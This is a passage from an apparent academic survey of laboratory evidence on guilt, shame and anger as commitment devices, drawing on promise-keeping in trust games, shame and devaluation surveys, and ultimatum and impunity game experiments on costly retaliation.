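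Vanberg then gave half the deciders a new partner. These deciders knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partner had exchanged with someone else. Recipients did not know whether they had been switched, so those who had received a promise had the same reason to hope for good treatment either way. If people keep promises to avoid disappointing others, a decider should treat a new partner who was promised something by someone else as well as a partner to whom he made the promise himself.

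Deciders who had made a promise and kept the same partner chose the generous option 73 per cent of the time. Those who had made a promise but were now paired with someone who had received a promise from another person chose it 54 per cent of the time. The two groups had similar beliefs about what their partners expected, averaging 0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Deciders who had made a promise and were then switched to a new partner were about equally generous whether or not that partner had received a promise. They were generous to 54 per cent of partners who had received one and 52 per cent of those who had not, although they thought that partners who had received one expected more (0.76 against 0.62).

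Vanberg's figures also suggest that promisers aren't just nicer people. When switched to a partner who had received someone else's promise, deciders were generous 54 per cent of the time, whether or not they had made a promise themselves. Chatting with the recipient didn't seem to be enough to explain promisers' generosity either, since deciders who stayed with their partner but had promised nothing were generous only 52 per cent of the time.

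Vanberg concludes that people value keeping promises for its own sake. He adds that guilt may still be the reason, because people can feel guilty about breaking their word as well as about disappointing someone. In his view, the two theories differ over what triggers guilt.

Ismayilov and Potters used a different design, in which the trustee's message reached the trustor only half the time. An undelivered promise cannot raise the trustor's expectations, so any effect it has on the trustee must come from having made it. The researchers too interpreted their results as evidence that people want to keep their word.

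### When a promise raises the stakes

Vanberg could vary expectations only by using promises that other people had made. Ederer and Stremitzer wanted to vary expectations while leaving the trustee's own promise in place. In their game, the trustee sends a message and the trustor decides whether to take part. A random device then determines whether the trustee can pay her anything. A reliable device lets him pay five times in six, and an unreliable one only once in six. Both players learn which device they have, but only the trustee learns immediately whether he can pay.

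Suppose he can pay. Honouring the trust in full gives him $10 and her $12, while giving nothing leaves him with $14. If she were sure that he would pay whenever possible, she would expect $10 on average with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. If his guilt sensitivity were 0.5, letting her down would therefore cause him guilt worth $5 with the reliable device, more than the $4 he would gain, but only $1 with the unreliable one. If he cared only about keeping his word, the device would make no difference, because he made the same promise before either of them knew which device they would get.

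Ederer and Stremitzer found that trustees gave more with the reliable device, and that most of the difference came from trustees who had made a promise. Trustors learned at the end whether payment had been possible, so trustees couldn't blame bad luck for not paying. However, each trustee stated in advance what he would do with each device, and seeing the two cases together may have encouraged some to treat them differently.

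Ederer and Stremitzer suggest that other people's expectations matter when one's own promise supports them. This would explain why Ellingsen and colleagues found no effect without promises and why Vanberg's deciders ignored expectations that someone else's promise had raised. It also fits the common intuition that breaking a promise is worse when the other person was counting on it. The evidence comes from separate experiments, though. Vanberg's design doesn't vary expectations while holding the decider's own promise fixed, and Ederer and Stremitzer's doesn't vary whom the trustee promised.

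They also estimated how sensitive each trustee was to guilt. Slightly under half showed no guilt aversion, and the rest varied widely. This fits Frank's population model, which predicts a lasting mixture of people who are bound by conscience and people who aren't, but many other theories would allow for the same variety.

### Measuring the feeling

Researchers in all these experiments inferred guilt from what people did, but Schniter and Sheremeta (2014), in *Predictable and predictive emotions*, asked people what they felt. Their 229 trustees each completed the sentence "I promise to transfer back" with a sum between $0 and $20. If the trustor opted out, she got $5 and the trustee got nothing. If she opted in, the trustee received $20 and decided how much to send her.

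Ninety-five per cent of the trustees promised to send more than the $5 the trustor would give up by coming in, and 87 per cent of the trustors who received such an offer came in. Of the trustees whose partners came in, 81 per cent sent at least what they had promised. Players then rated how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions. Trustees who had broken their promises reported more guilt and shame, and less pride, than those who had kept them.

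Schniter and Sheremeta then surprised players with a second game between the same partners, and let trustees send a message before it began. Some trustees who had broken their promises apologised. The emotions players had reported after the first game helped predict who would apologise and which trustors would trust again.

Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au had found a similar pattern in *The Effects of Feelings of Guilt* (2003). Players who felt guilty after making a selfish offer in an ultimatum game tended to be more generous when they played again a week later.

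Both studies show guilt improving people's conduct after they have done wrong, as Trivers's account of reciprocal favours would suggest. They are weaker evidence that guilt prevents the wrong in the first place. The trustees who reported guilt in Schniter and Sheremeta's first game are the ones it failed to stop. A survey taken afterwards also misses people who stayed honest because they expected to feel guilty, and these people matter most to Hirshleifer's and Frank's arguments. To identify them, researchers would have to measure trustees' expected guilt before they choose.

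For *The Neural Circuitry of a Broken Promise* (2009), Thomas Baumgartner and colleagues scanned trustees' brains as they made promises and decided whether to keep them. Breaking a promise was associated with greater activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and anterior cingulate cortex, which are involved in control and conflict, and in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. Activity at earlier stages, including when trustees made the promise, helped predict who would later break it.

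Luke Chang and colleagues looked for direct evidence of guilt aversion in *Triangulating the Neural, Psychological, and Economic Bases of Guilt Aversion* (2011). When trustees returned as much as they believed their partners expected, the insula and anterior cingulate cortex were more active, among other regions. When they returned less, regions associated with reward were more active. Trustees also said they would have felt guiltier if they had returned less. These reports come closer than most evidence to measuring the guilt people avoid.

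The scans alone don't identify guilt. The insula also responds to pain and disgust, and the anterior cingulate to many kinds of difficult choice, so activity there could reflect guilt, fear of disapproval or indecision. The scans also show which activity accompanies a decision, but not whether it caused the decision. Schniter and Sheremeta observe that physiological measures often can't detect social emotions and that self-reports may be the best direct evidence available.

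### What trustors count on

Trustors who received a promise in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment gained on average by believing it. In the sessions where staying out paid $5, 92 per cent of them came in. Since 75 per cent of promisers honoured trust, coming in was worth $7.50 on average. In the sessions where staying out paid $7, 67 per cent came in after a promise, and doing so was worth $8.30. Trustors who had no chance to receive a note would have averaged only $4.40 by coming in in the $5 sessions and $2.50 in the $7 sessions, less than staying out paid.

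Promising paid even better for trustees who meant to cheat. Because 92 per cent of trustors opted in, a trustee in the $5 game who made a promise could expect about $9.60 if he kept it and about $13.25 if he broke it. A cheat could write the same note as an honest person, so trustors had reason to believe the notes only because most of the trustees who wrote them felt bound by them, or acted as if they did.

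Trustors may therefore rely on promises without judging anyone's character. They could not see or hear the person making the promise, and they needed only a rough idea of how often people keep their word. Hirshleifer and Frank's argument also depends on trustors recognising people with a conscience.

In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether strangers can recognise cooperators. Groups of three talked for up to half an hour. Each person then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, choosing in private, and predicted what each partner would do.

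About 74 per cent of choices were cooperative, so random predictions of cooperation would be right 74 per cent of the time and random predictions of defection 26 per cent. The participants' predictions of cooperation were right 81 per cent of the time and their predictions of defection 57 per cent. Both rates are well above chance, particularly the rate for defection.

The participants' accuracy is less impressive when all their predictions are counted. Judging by the figures, they predicted cooperation about 81 per cent of the time and were right about 76 per cent of the time overall. Random guesses in the same proportions would have been right about 65 per cent of the time, but always predicting cooperation would have been right 74 per cent of the time.

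The same figures imply that participants recognised about 89 per cent of cooperators but only 40 per cent of defectors. If trustors in the trust game described earlier were this accurate and trusted only those who looked honest, an honest trustee would average about 9.5 and a cheat about 10.4. Trustors would need to spot just over half of the cheats for honesty to pay better. The comparison is rough because the prisoner's dilemma is a different game, and people may be harder or easier to read in it.

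It is also unclear what the participants were picking up on. A conversation can create goodwill as well as reveal character, so two people who get on may both cooperate and expect each other to. Players who could discuss the game could also make promises, which were informative in the other experiments even when written. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay likewise found that people could predict each other's choices after meeting face to face, in games the experimenters had announced beforehand.

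The evidence that promises bind people, and that strangers count on them, is therefore stronger than the evidence that guilt is the cause. Guilt would explain why a person's own promise matters so much and why it matters more when someone is relying on it. But a habit of keeping promises, or a wish to think of oneself as honest, could lead to much of the same behaviour. None of these experiments changed how guilty people expected to feel while keeping everything else about the promise the same.

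Most of these trustees also had only about $4 to gain by cheating, and they decided within minutes of making their promises. Guilt that outweighs $4 may not stop people from breaking a promise when thousands are at stake, as on television game shows, or when a year has passed since they made it.

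## Surveys and experiments on shame

Many of the trustees in the previous section kept promises to strangers who would never learn their names. Guilt could explain that, but shame may not if it depends on other people finding out. In that case, a trustee in an anonymous experiment has little shame to fear, and a trustor who understands this has little reason to count on shame to make the trustee keep a promise.

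### Shame as a forecast of disapproval

Early humans relied on their neighbours for food when ill, help with children and support in quarrels, so being valued less by them was dangerous. In *Shame closely tracks the threat of devaluation by others, even across cultures* (2016), Sznycer, Tooby and colleagues argue that shame evolved as a defence against this loss of value, which they call devaluation. On their account, people feel shame when damaging information about them reaches others or might do so. Shame deters them from acts whose benefits would be smaller than the resulting loss of regard, makes them try to stop the information from spreading, and limits the harm if it spreads anyway.

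Someone thinking of stealing, for example, has to weigh what he would take against the help he would lose. Leda Cosmides, one of the theory's developers, points out in UC Santa Barbara's *The Universality of Shame* that learning of others' disapproval after the act would be too late. If the theory is right, then even before anyone reacts, the shame a person imagines feeling should match how badly others would think of him.

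To test this, the researchers wrote 29 short scenarios, such as taking poor care of one's children, being ungenerous or having poor table manners. One group rated how much shame they would feel in each situation, from 1 to 7. A second group rated how negatively they would view someone of their own sex and age in the same situation. The researchers averaged the ratings for each scenario and compared the two sets of averages. Because different people gave the two kinds of rating, nobody could adjust one to fit the other.

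The United States, India and Israel are large societies in contact with one another, so shared culture might explain similar results. Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues therefore ran a shorter version of the study in 15 small communities, including Shuar forager-gardeners in the Ecuadorian Amazon, herders in Tuva and farmers in Nepal. They reported the results in *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame* (2018).

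| Sample | People | Scenarios | Correlation between shame and devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 118 | 29 | 0.69 |
| India | 155 | 29 | 0.79 |
| Israel | 165 | 24 | 0.67 |
| 15 small communities | 899 | 12 | 0.84 on average (0.69 to 0.94) |

Shame in one place also correlated with disapproval in others. The correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 between the three countries and averaged 0.69 between the small communities.

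In a further survey in the United States and India, shame correlated with devaluation at about 0.8. The correlations were 0.37 and 0.57 for anxiety, and 0.23 and 0.36 for sadness. The researchers chose these two emotions partly because people were unlikely to treat them as synonyms for shame, as they might treat guilt. The survey therefore does not show whether guilt would have correlated with devaluation just as strongly.

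*The Shame System Operates With High Precision* reports that in the United States and India, the acts people rate as more shameful also draw more disapproval. This holds even among acts of roughly equal disgrace, not only between acts that differ as obviously as neglecting a child and having bad table manners.

However, these correlations compare scenarios rather than people. If a third of the respondents had felt no shame about anything, average shame would have been lower but could have matched disapproval just as closely. A trustor needs to know whether her particular trustee would feel shame, which these correlations don't show.

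The surveys are also weak evidence of how people behave. Sznycer and colleagues argue that imagined shame is the right thing to measure, since people have to choose before they see how others react. That is reasonable, but no respondent stood to gain anything by stealing. We can't infer from the ratings how much money would outweigh a shame score of 6 out of 7, or whether people who expect to feel ashamed behave better.

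### Shame in the innocent

Other psychologists, including June Tangney, trace shame to a person's own standards. They think people feel ashamed when they attribute a failure to a lasting defect in themselves, and guilty when they blame something specific they did. A student who fails an exam might feel ashamed if he thinks he is stupid and guilty if he thinks he should have worked harder. Tangney and colleagues asked people to describe past episodes of shame and guilt, and found that they were no more likely to have been with others when they felt shame than when they felt guilt. If this view is right, shame could lead a trustee to keep his word even when no one is watching, provided he thinks that breaking it would show him to be a bad person.

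The surveys can't show which of the two views is right, because most people's standards resemble those of their neighbours. The views differ on whether an innocent person feels shame when others believe they are guilty. Robertson, Sznycer and colleagues tested this case in two experiments in *The true trigger of shame* (2018).

In one experiment, American adults imagined working in a bar where five waiters pool their tips. They put their own $50 note into the tip box and take out $50 in change. In one version, nobody else is there. In another, two co-workers come in looking for a lost phone and might see the hand in the box. In the third, the co-workers stare straight at it. The act is equally honest each time, but people expected to feel more shame when someone might have seen them than when they were alone. They expected slightly more shame still when the co-workers were staring, though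 that last difference could have been chance. The urge to avoid eye contact or leave rose more clearly.

In the second experiment, which used real groups, 57 women met in person and then played a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to put into a common pot that grows and is split equally. Each player does best by giving nothing, but the group does best if everyone gives everything. The experimenters told each woman that all the others had given everything. They then told some, chosen at random, that they had given too little and so nobody wanted to keep working with them, and told the rest that everybody wanted to keep working with them.

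The rejected women reported more shame, regardless of how much they had given. Rejection had about the same effect among the 25 who had given everything, though with so few people the result was only borderline significant.

Disapproval is evidently enough to cause shame in someone who has done no wrong, though private failure may cause it too. For promises, the most informative comparison is among the women whom the group had accepted, because those who had given little resemble a trustee who cheats and gets away with it. They felt no more shame than those who had given everything, but with only about twenty women to compare, the study could have missed a modest difference.

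Shame is also a weaker reason to be honest if people feel it when they are wrongly suspected. Imagine a trustee who would gain 4 by cheating and finds being suspected as bad as losing 10. If others would suspect him 70 per cent of the time when he cheated and 40 per cent of the time when he didn't, cheating would add only 3 to his expected shame. That is less than the 4 he would gain, so he cheats. If honest people were never suspected, cheating would add 7 and he would keep his word.

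### Repairing and hiding

Even if shame fails to prevent a betrayal, it might make the trustee put things right afterwards. Psychologists have disagreed about whether it does. *Moral emotions in decision making* (de Hooge, 2008) describes studies in which people recalled a time they had felt ashamed. Some did not link shame to any particular action, while others found that people wanted both to disappear and to make amends.

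De Hooge suggests that researchers had confused situations where shame bears directly on what a person is doing with situations where it doesn't. A dancer who falls over in a competition might try harder in the next round, where her shame is relevant. She might also be rude to strangers on the train home, where it isn't. Breugelmans, De Hooge and Zeelenberg (2008), in *Not so ugly after all*, concluded that shame acts as a commitment device when it is relevant to the situation. According to Robertson and colleagues, ashamed people in that research benefited those who had seen the shameful act, at a cost to themselves. This gives little reason to expect the same benefit for a trustor who never learned that her partner had cheated her.

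Across five studies, *Restore and protect motivations following shame* (de Hooge, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2010) found that ashamed people approached others when they had a chance to restore their self-image and withdrew when they had none or the attempt was too risky. *A functionalist account of shame-induced behaviour* (2011) adds that people usually try to repair their self-image first. Their wish to repair it weakens as repair gets harder or riskier, while their wish to protect themselves from further damage stays the same. An ashamed trustee might therefore repay what he took if he could, but avoid the trustor if he had already spent it.

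Shame can lead to deception and threats as well as avoidance. Sznycer and Cohen (2021), in *Are Emotions Natural Kinds After All?*, asked people in the United States and India about 27 discreditable acts and traits. The more shame an act or trait evoked, the stronger the urge to hide, lie, destroy evidence and threaten witnesses. Sznycer and Cohen contrast a thief caught in the act with one who hears footsteps approaching. Both may stop stealing, but only the first has a reason to make excuses and look ashamed, since the second would give himself away by doing so.

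These were again answers to a questionnaire, and wanting to threaten a witness is very different from doing it. Still, the answers suggest that the betrayals people find most shameful are also the ones they would try hardest to cover up.

### The threat of exposure

In *Shame and honour drive cooperation* (2011), Jacquet, Hauert and colleagues tested whether the prospect of public exposure changes what people do with real money. They recruited 180 first-year students at the University of British Columbia and divided them into groups of six classmates. Each student had $12 and chose in each of 12 rounds whether to put $1 into a common pool. The experimenters doubled the pool and shared it equally among the group, so contributing a dollar cost a student about 67 cents.

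Players used the names of obscure Greek gods as pseudonyms. In ten groups, the experimenters announced at the start that after round 10 the two players who had given least would have to come to the front and write their names under the words "I donated least". In ten other groups, the two who had given most would do the same under "I donated most". In the remaining ten groups, everyone stayed anonymous.

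Over the first ten rounds, the groups facing shame gave an average of $33.80 out of a possible $60, while the anonymous groups gave $22.10. After subtracting what each player got back from the pool, the extra giving cost about $1.30 per player. This is evidence that people will pay to avoid exposure, but the sum is small.

Giving in the shame groups fell once the experimenters had carried out the threat. In the final round, the exposed players gave 15 cents on average, and those who had stayed anonymous gave 34 cents. The exposed players had given the least all along, so their low average may be due more to their stinginess than to exposure. One would expect giving to fall if people had been giving to avoid exposure, since by then nobody faced any further exposure.

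It is less clear that the players feared shame. The prospect of honour raised giving by almost as much, to $32.60, so any kind of attention might have worked. In a follow-up article, *Could shame and honor save cooperation?*, Jacquet, Hauert and colleagues (2012) say they did not examine whether anyone felt ashamed. They suggest exposing two players at random to test whether people respond to exposure itself or to being exposed as the least generous. Some players did describe trying to stay out of the bottom two, and one tried "to donate as little as possible without being exposed".

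The students also knew they would keep seeing one another in class. Arne Traulsen, one of the experimenters, suggested in a UBC news release that having a real reputation at stake might be necessary for shame and honour to work elsewhere.

### Shame and guilt as backing for a promise

A trustee who would feel ashamed of a betrayal can keep his word, or break it and hide what he did. Suppose he gets 10 by honouring the trust and 14 by betraying it, and discovery would be as bad for him as losing 10. If the chance of discovery is 70 per cent, betrayal brings him 14 − 7 = 7, so he keeps his word. But if he can spend 1 to cut that chance to 20 per cent, betrayal brings him 14 − 1 − 2 = 11, so he breaks it. A trustee who would feel guilt as bad as losing 7 gains nothing by hiding the betrayal, because he would still know what he had done. Sznycer and colleagues give the example of infidelity,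 which a person who feels guilt and shame might avoid, while one who feels only shame might commit it in secret.

Shame also depends on how much a person needs the people who would disapprove. Under Sznycer and colleagues' theory, people who have high status or can easily find new partners should feel less of it. Shame would then give a rich landlord less reason to keep a promise to a tenant than it would give the tenant to keep a promise to him.

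In one respect, shame is easier to rely on than guilt. A trustor will find it hard to tell whether a stranger has a conscience, but she can often tell whether others would hear of his betrayal, and she can make that more likely by asking him to promise in front of his friends. If people broadly agree about what is disgraceful, as the surveys suggest, she can also guess fairly well what his friends would think.

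The more accurately shame predicts how much regard a person would lose, the less it may add to his commitment. A trustee who calmly weighed the harm of losing his friends' good opinion would keep the same promises without feeling anything. Shame makes a difference if people would otherwise overlook or discount that harm, or if shame hurts more than the loss of regard would harm them. The surveys can't show whether shame hurts more, because they compare it with disapproval and not with the harm that disapproval causes.

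An audience can make threats more credible in the same way. Sznycer and colleagues mention eighteenth-century European aristocrats, for whom it was shameful to accept a public insult without challenging the offender to a duel. In the theft game, an owner loses an extra 4 by retaliating, so he would retaliate if the shame of his neighbours knowing he had let the thief go would outweigh that loss. If nobody else knew about the theft, shame would give him no reason to retaliate, though he might still be angry enough to do so.

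## Laboratory experiments on anger and costly retaliation

Experimenters have mostly used the ultimatum game to test whether anger makes people retaliate at a loss. In this game, a responder who rejects a low offer gives up a little money and usually costs the proposer much more.

### Why people reject low offers

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced the ultimatum game in 1982. Responders nearly always accept an equal split but often reject offers of less than 40 per cent, according to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*. Xiao and Houser (2005) note in *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior* that roughly half of responders reject offers of about 20 per cent.

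A proposer who knows these figures has reason to take a threat of rejection seriously, whatever causes the rejections. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* describes two possible causes. Responders may care about how the money is divided, or want to see greed punished, so rejecting gets them what they want. Or a low offer may make them so angry that they reject it without considering what they gain. Hirshleifer and Frank's argument depends on anger causing at least some of the rejections.

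Madan Pillutla and Keith Murnighan argued in 1996 that anger leads responders to reject low offers in the ultimatum game. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* cites them for the idea that responders find a low offer insulting because it implies that the proposer expected them to put up with it.

In 2003, Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned the brains of responders in the ultimatum game and found that rejection rates rose with activity in the anterior insula, though activity there isn't specific to anger. Responders also reject far fewer low offers when they think a computer made them. The comparison doesn't show whether this is because they have no reason to be angry at a computer or because they can't punish it by making it lose money.

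Xiao and Houser tested whether responders reject offers partly to express their feelings. Pairs of students at George Mason University divided $20. In 62 pairs, the responder could only accept or reject the proposer's offer. In the other 86, the responder could also write the proposer a note, which arrived with the decision and so could not influence the offer.

Responders who could not send a note rejected 12 of the 20 offers of $4 or less, while those who could send one rejected 6 of 19. Most of those who could send a note after such an offer used it to complain, including one who accepted and wrote, "You suck, you are lucky I'm broke!" The samples are small, and the difference in rejection rates is significant only on a one-tailed test.

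Xiao and Houser suggest several reasons why a responder might write a note instead of rejecting an offer. Writing the note may relieve the anger, it may serve as a cheap punishment, or it may let the responder take the money without seeming to accept an inferior position.

In all three cases, the note weakens the threat. When responders couldn't write, they rejected half of the offers of exactly $4, so proposers who made them earned $8 on average. Those who offered $8 earned about $10.80 on average, because responders rejected only about one in ten of these offers. When responders could write, they rejected only a fifth of the $4 offers, and proposers who made them earned $12.80 on average. Offering $4 was then more profitable than offering $8, although the responders were evidently still angry.

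### Punishment in groups

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied retaliation in larger groups in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002). Members of four-person groups chose how much money to put into a common pot. After seeing what the others had given, each could pay to reduce another member's earnings. The experimenters changed the groups every round, so punishers would not benefit if a low contributor gave more later.

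In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, people punished low contributors even though doing so cost them money, and contributions were much higher than when punishment was impossible. When asked to imagine meeting someone who had given far less than they had, most participants said they would be angry. They also expected others to be angry with them if they gave too little. This expectation is as relevant to the commitment theory as the anger itself, because retaliation can deter people only if they foresee it. However, both answers concerned imagined situations, and a desire to enforce a fair rule, rather than anger, could produce the same punishments.

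People will even pay to punish unfairness towards somebody else. Anger at being wronged can't directly explain this, because the onlooker hasn't been wronged.

### Rejections that punish nobody

In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues reported results from what they called the impunity game, in which the responder cannot punish the proposer by rejecting an offer. If the proposer keeps 800 yen and offers 200, the responder can take the 200 or leave with nothing, and the proposer gets his 800 either way.

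A responder who wants equality should accept, because refusing widens the gap from 600 yen to 800. A responder who wants to punish greed has only one reason to refuse, which is that the proposer will learn of the refusal and may feel rebuked. The researchers therefore added a private version in which the proposer never finds out.

The experiments used three procedures. Some responders said in advance how they would answer each possible offer, some answered a single offer, and some answered a series of one-shot offers. Between 60 and 70 per cent rejected unfair offers in the ordinary ultimatum game, compared with 30 to 40 per cent in the impunity game and about the same share in its private version.

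Yamagishi and colleagues interpret these private refusals as emotional commitment. They argue that anger or moral disgust makes people disregard immediate consequences, which preserves their integrity and, over time, earns them a reputation for not tolerating unfair treatment. A refusal that nobody learns about cannot deter anyone. But if anger disappeared whenever retaliation was pointless, it would also disappear after a theft, when deterrence has already failed. The private refusals suggest that some people stay angry even when retaliating would achieve nothing.

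By the same figures, about half of the rejections in the ordinary game depended on hurting the proposer. Those responders may have been angry too, but they still cared about the consequences of rejecting.

Yamagishi's responders may also have suspected that an experimenter knew what they had chosen, even though their decisions were sealed. Ma, Li and colleagues (2012) point out in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* that the responders handed him their envelopes, which he later brought back with any money they had accepted.

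Ma and colleagues ran the impunity game with 427 students in Hefei, China. Each student took an envelope containing cash and an offer, and went alone into a cubicle. He took the money or left it, then sealed the envelope and dropped it into a ballot box. For other students, an experimenter sat in the cubicle and watched. The offers supposedly came from earlier participants, although the experimenters had made them up. These are the rejection rates when the proposer kept 8 yuan and offered 2:

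| | Proposer would learn of the choice | Proposer would not learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter watching | 59% | 58% |
| Nobody watching | 53% | 31% |

More than half of the students refused when either the proposer or an experimenter was a witness. When there was no witness, 31 per cent of the 83 students still left the money. This supports Yamagishi's claim that some people refuse for private reasons, but it also suggests that reputation accounts for many of the other refusals.

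The students also marked on a sheet how they would answer each possible offer, with no money at stake. In the fully private condition, 36 per cent said they would refuse 2 yuan out of 10, and only 8 per cent would refuse an equal split. But 26 per cent said they would refuse 9 yuan out of 10, which is hard to attribute to anger. Some people may dislike unequal splits, even those in their favour.

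*Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* offers a similar explanation: responders in the impunity game want to show they won't take part in an unfair exchange. In the private version they could show this only to themselves, so pride or self-respect might describe their motive better than anger does. The stakes were also low, since two yuan was worth about 30 US cents, and people who give that up on principle might not give up a week's pay.

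Another experiment found little sign of such refusals. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* recorded electrical activity in responders' brains and facial muscles during the ultimatum and impunity games. Rejections fell to a minimum when they couldn't hurt the proposer, which the paper took as evidence that preferences about outcomes matter more than emotions. The size of the private effect therefore seems to vary a good deal between experiments.

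Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2012) argue in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* that even ordinary ultimatum rejections are not evidence of strong reciprocity, the willingness to reward cooperators and punish cheats at one's own expense. If many responders reject offers because they feel insulted, a theory about protecting one's own interests fits their behavior better than one about upholding fairness for everyone.

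### When frustration becomes anger

The model described earlier gave the owner's anger a fixed strength. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games*, make it depend on what he expected. A person is frustrated when the best he can still get is less than he expected at the start:

frustration = what he expected − the most he can still get

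If the difference is negative, frustration is zero. A frustrated person then values hurting whoever he blames. In the simplest version, he blames the other player for all of it, and an action is worth

his own money − *t* × frustration × the other player's money

where *t* measures how hot-tempered he is.

Suppose a proposer can split the money fairly, 2 each, or make a greedy offer that gives her 3 and the responder 1. The fair split takes effect automatically, but the responder can reject the greedy offer and leave both with nothing. If he was sure she would be fair, the greedy offer frustrates him by 2 − 1 = 1. Accepting is then worth 1 − 3*t* to him and rejecting is worth 0, so he rejects if *t* is above 1/3.

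Suppose he thought the two offers equally likely and planned to accept either. He expected 1.5 on average, so the greedy offer frustrates him by only 0.5. Accepting it is worth 1 − 1.5*t* to him, and he rejects it only if *t* is above 2/3. If he was certain she would make the greedy offer, he isn't frustrated and accepts it whatever the value of *t*.

A hot temper therefore doesn't protect someone who expects to be treated badly. If *t* is above 1/3, there are two stable outcomes. In one, the responder expects a fair offer and would reject a greedy one, so the proposer makes a fair offer. In the other, he expects a greedy offer and would accept it, so she makes one. Two equally hot-tempered people could be treated differently because one has learned to expect less.

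The model also makes anger backward-looking, as a commitment device has to be. If the fair split would have given the responder 3 instead of 2, with nothing else changed, the greedy offer would frustrate him by 2, and he would reject it if *t* was above 1/6. The better offer is no longer available, so a responder who considered only his current choices would ignore it.

Battigalli and colleagues prove that in games of this kind, with one leader and one follower, a follower who is prone to anger does at least as well in equilibrium as one who isn't. The result depends on players correctly anticipating each other. In their equilibria without randomised choices, nobody is frustrated, because the threat of anger has already worked. Outside equilibrium, when a proposer misjudges a hot-tempered responder, both lose money.

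### How a stated threat can feed anger

Dufwenberg and colleagues extend this model to explicit threats. Someone who makes a threat expects better treatment if he thinks the other person believes it. If she then defies him, he is more disappointed, so he gets angrier and is more likely to carry out the threat. In the example above, if a threat raised the responder's confidence in a fair offer from one half to certainty, he would need only half as strong a temper to reject a greedy one.

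Guilt aversion can also make promises self-fulfilling, but it works through a different belief. A trustee who makes a promise feels guilty if he gives the trustor less than he thinks the trustor expects. A responder who makes a threat gets angry if he receives less than he himself expected, so the threat adds to his anger only if he thinks somebody believes it.

To test this, the researchers had 294 people at Virginia Tech play 20 rounds of the grabbing game described earlier, against changing partners. A grab always took $10 from the second player, who then had between $1 and $5 left to lose by punishing it. In half the sessions, the second player could send a message. These are the results for the simpler of two versions, in which the message came before the first player's choice:

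| Cost of punishing | Shared, no messages | Shared, with messages | Grabs punished, no messages | Grabs punished, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 68% | 85% | 65% | 50% |
| $2 | 65% | 75% | 48% | 50% |
| $3 | 35% | 63% | 38% | 31% |
| $4 | 14% | 35% | 23% | 24% |
| $5 | 8% | 25% | 8% | 20% |

Allowing messages increased sharing at every cost of punishment. But second players punished much less often as punishment became more expensive, even though each grab took the same $10 from them. If anger drove the punishment, fairly small increases in price could outweigh it. First players apparently expected this, because they also shared much less when punishment cost more.

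About half of the messages in this version were threats. First players shared 66 per cent of the time after a threat and 46 per cent after any other message. When a first player grabbed, second players punished 43 per cent of the time if they had sent a threat and 18 per cent if they had written something else.

In the other version, the first player had to grab twice, and the second player could send a message after the first grab. First players backed down 55 per cent of the time after a threat and 34 per cent after a message that wasn't a threat, so threats could still work on players who had already grabbed once.

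People chose whether to threaten, and those who said they were more willing to punish unfairness sent more threats. Character could therefore explain some of the difference in punishment between people who threatened and people who didn't. However, the same person was more likely to punish in rounds when he had made a threat than in other rounds.

Second players who said they were more confident that the first player would share were more likely to punish a grab, as the frustration model predicts. A player who cared only about money, or about how evenly it was divided, would have no reason to let his earlier expectations affect his choice.

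Even so, a second player might punish because he had said he would. Vanberg found that people keep promises partly because they gave their word, and the same could be true of threats. Dufwenberg and colleagues asked second players about their anger only after the last round. Those who reported more anger had punished more often, and those who had mostly sent threats said they were slightly angrier about grabs. But people may have adjusted their recollections to fit what they had done, and a wish to be consistent could explain some of the punishment.

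Threats also led first players to expect more punishment than second players planned. Without messages, first players put the chance of punishment at 41 per cent on average, and second players put their own chance of punishing at 38 per cent. With messages, the figures were 60 and 45 per cent. More than half of the second players who threatened and were defied did not punish. Much of the deterrence may therefore have come from bluffing, which works only as long as most first players don't test it.

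### Angry faces

A 2014 experiment by Lawrence Ian Reed, Peter DeScioli and Steven Pinker, which Reed and DeScioli later reviewed, tested whether an angry face makes a threat more credible. Before making an offer in an online ultimatum game for one dollar, each proposer saw a written demand from the responder and a short video of her face. The woman in the video was an actress whom the experimenters had trained to look angry or neutral.

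Some proposers read that the responder would accept nothing below 50 per cent of the money, which was believable because responders often reject offers of less than half. Others read that she would accept nothing below 70 per cent. This threat was harder to believe, since carrying it out could mean turning down half the money or more.

Proposers offered more, on average, when the woman demanding 70 per cent looked angry. Her expression made no difference to the average offer when she demanded 50 per cent. If an angry face simply intimidated proposers or made them feel guilty, it would probably have raised offers in both cases. The angry face therefore seems to have made a doubtful threat more believable and added little to one that proposers already believed.

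The experiment shows that people respond to an angry face, but not that they are right to, because the actress was following instructions and her expression was no evidence of what she would accept. If an actress can produce the effect on request, a calm responder who acts well might too, which is the problem of mimics again. Proposers also had little to lose by misjudging the responder, because they were dividing only a dollar.

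According to Battigalli and colleagues, a 2018 study by Boris van Leeuwen and colleagues found that facial cues predict destructive behaviour and that people can recognise to some degree who is prone to it. Together, the two experiments suggest that observers can partly read temper and act on what they see. Neither shows whether observers read it accurately enough for real anger to do better than a good imitation.

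### The cost of misdirected anger

Anger can lose people money even when it deters. In the Virginia Tech experiment, about 15 per cent of all games ended in punishment, which left both players with nothing, and this share did not clearly decline over the 20 rounds. Messages still raised the two players' combined earnings by about a dollar per game, because they prevented enough grabs to outweigh the losses from punishment. Second players earned more with messages, while first players earned less.

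Outside the laboratory, the person punished can usually hit back, and retaliation can grow into a feud. The frustration model gives some reason to think that clear warnings reduce this risk, because someone who grabs expecting to be punished is not disappointed by the punishment, while someone who expected to get away with it may become angry in turn.

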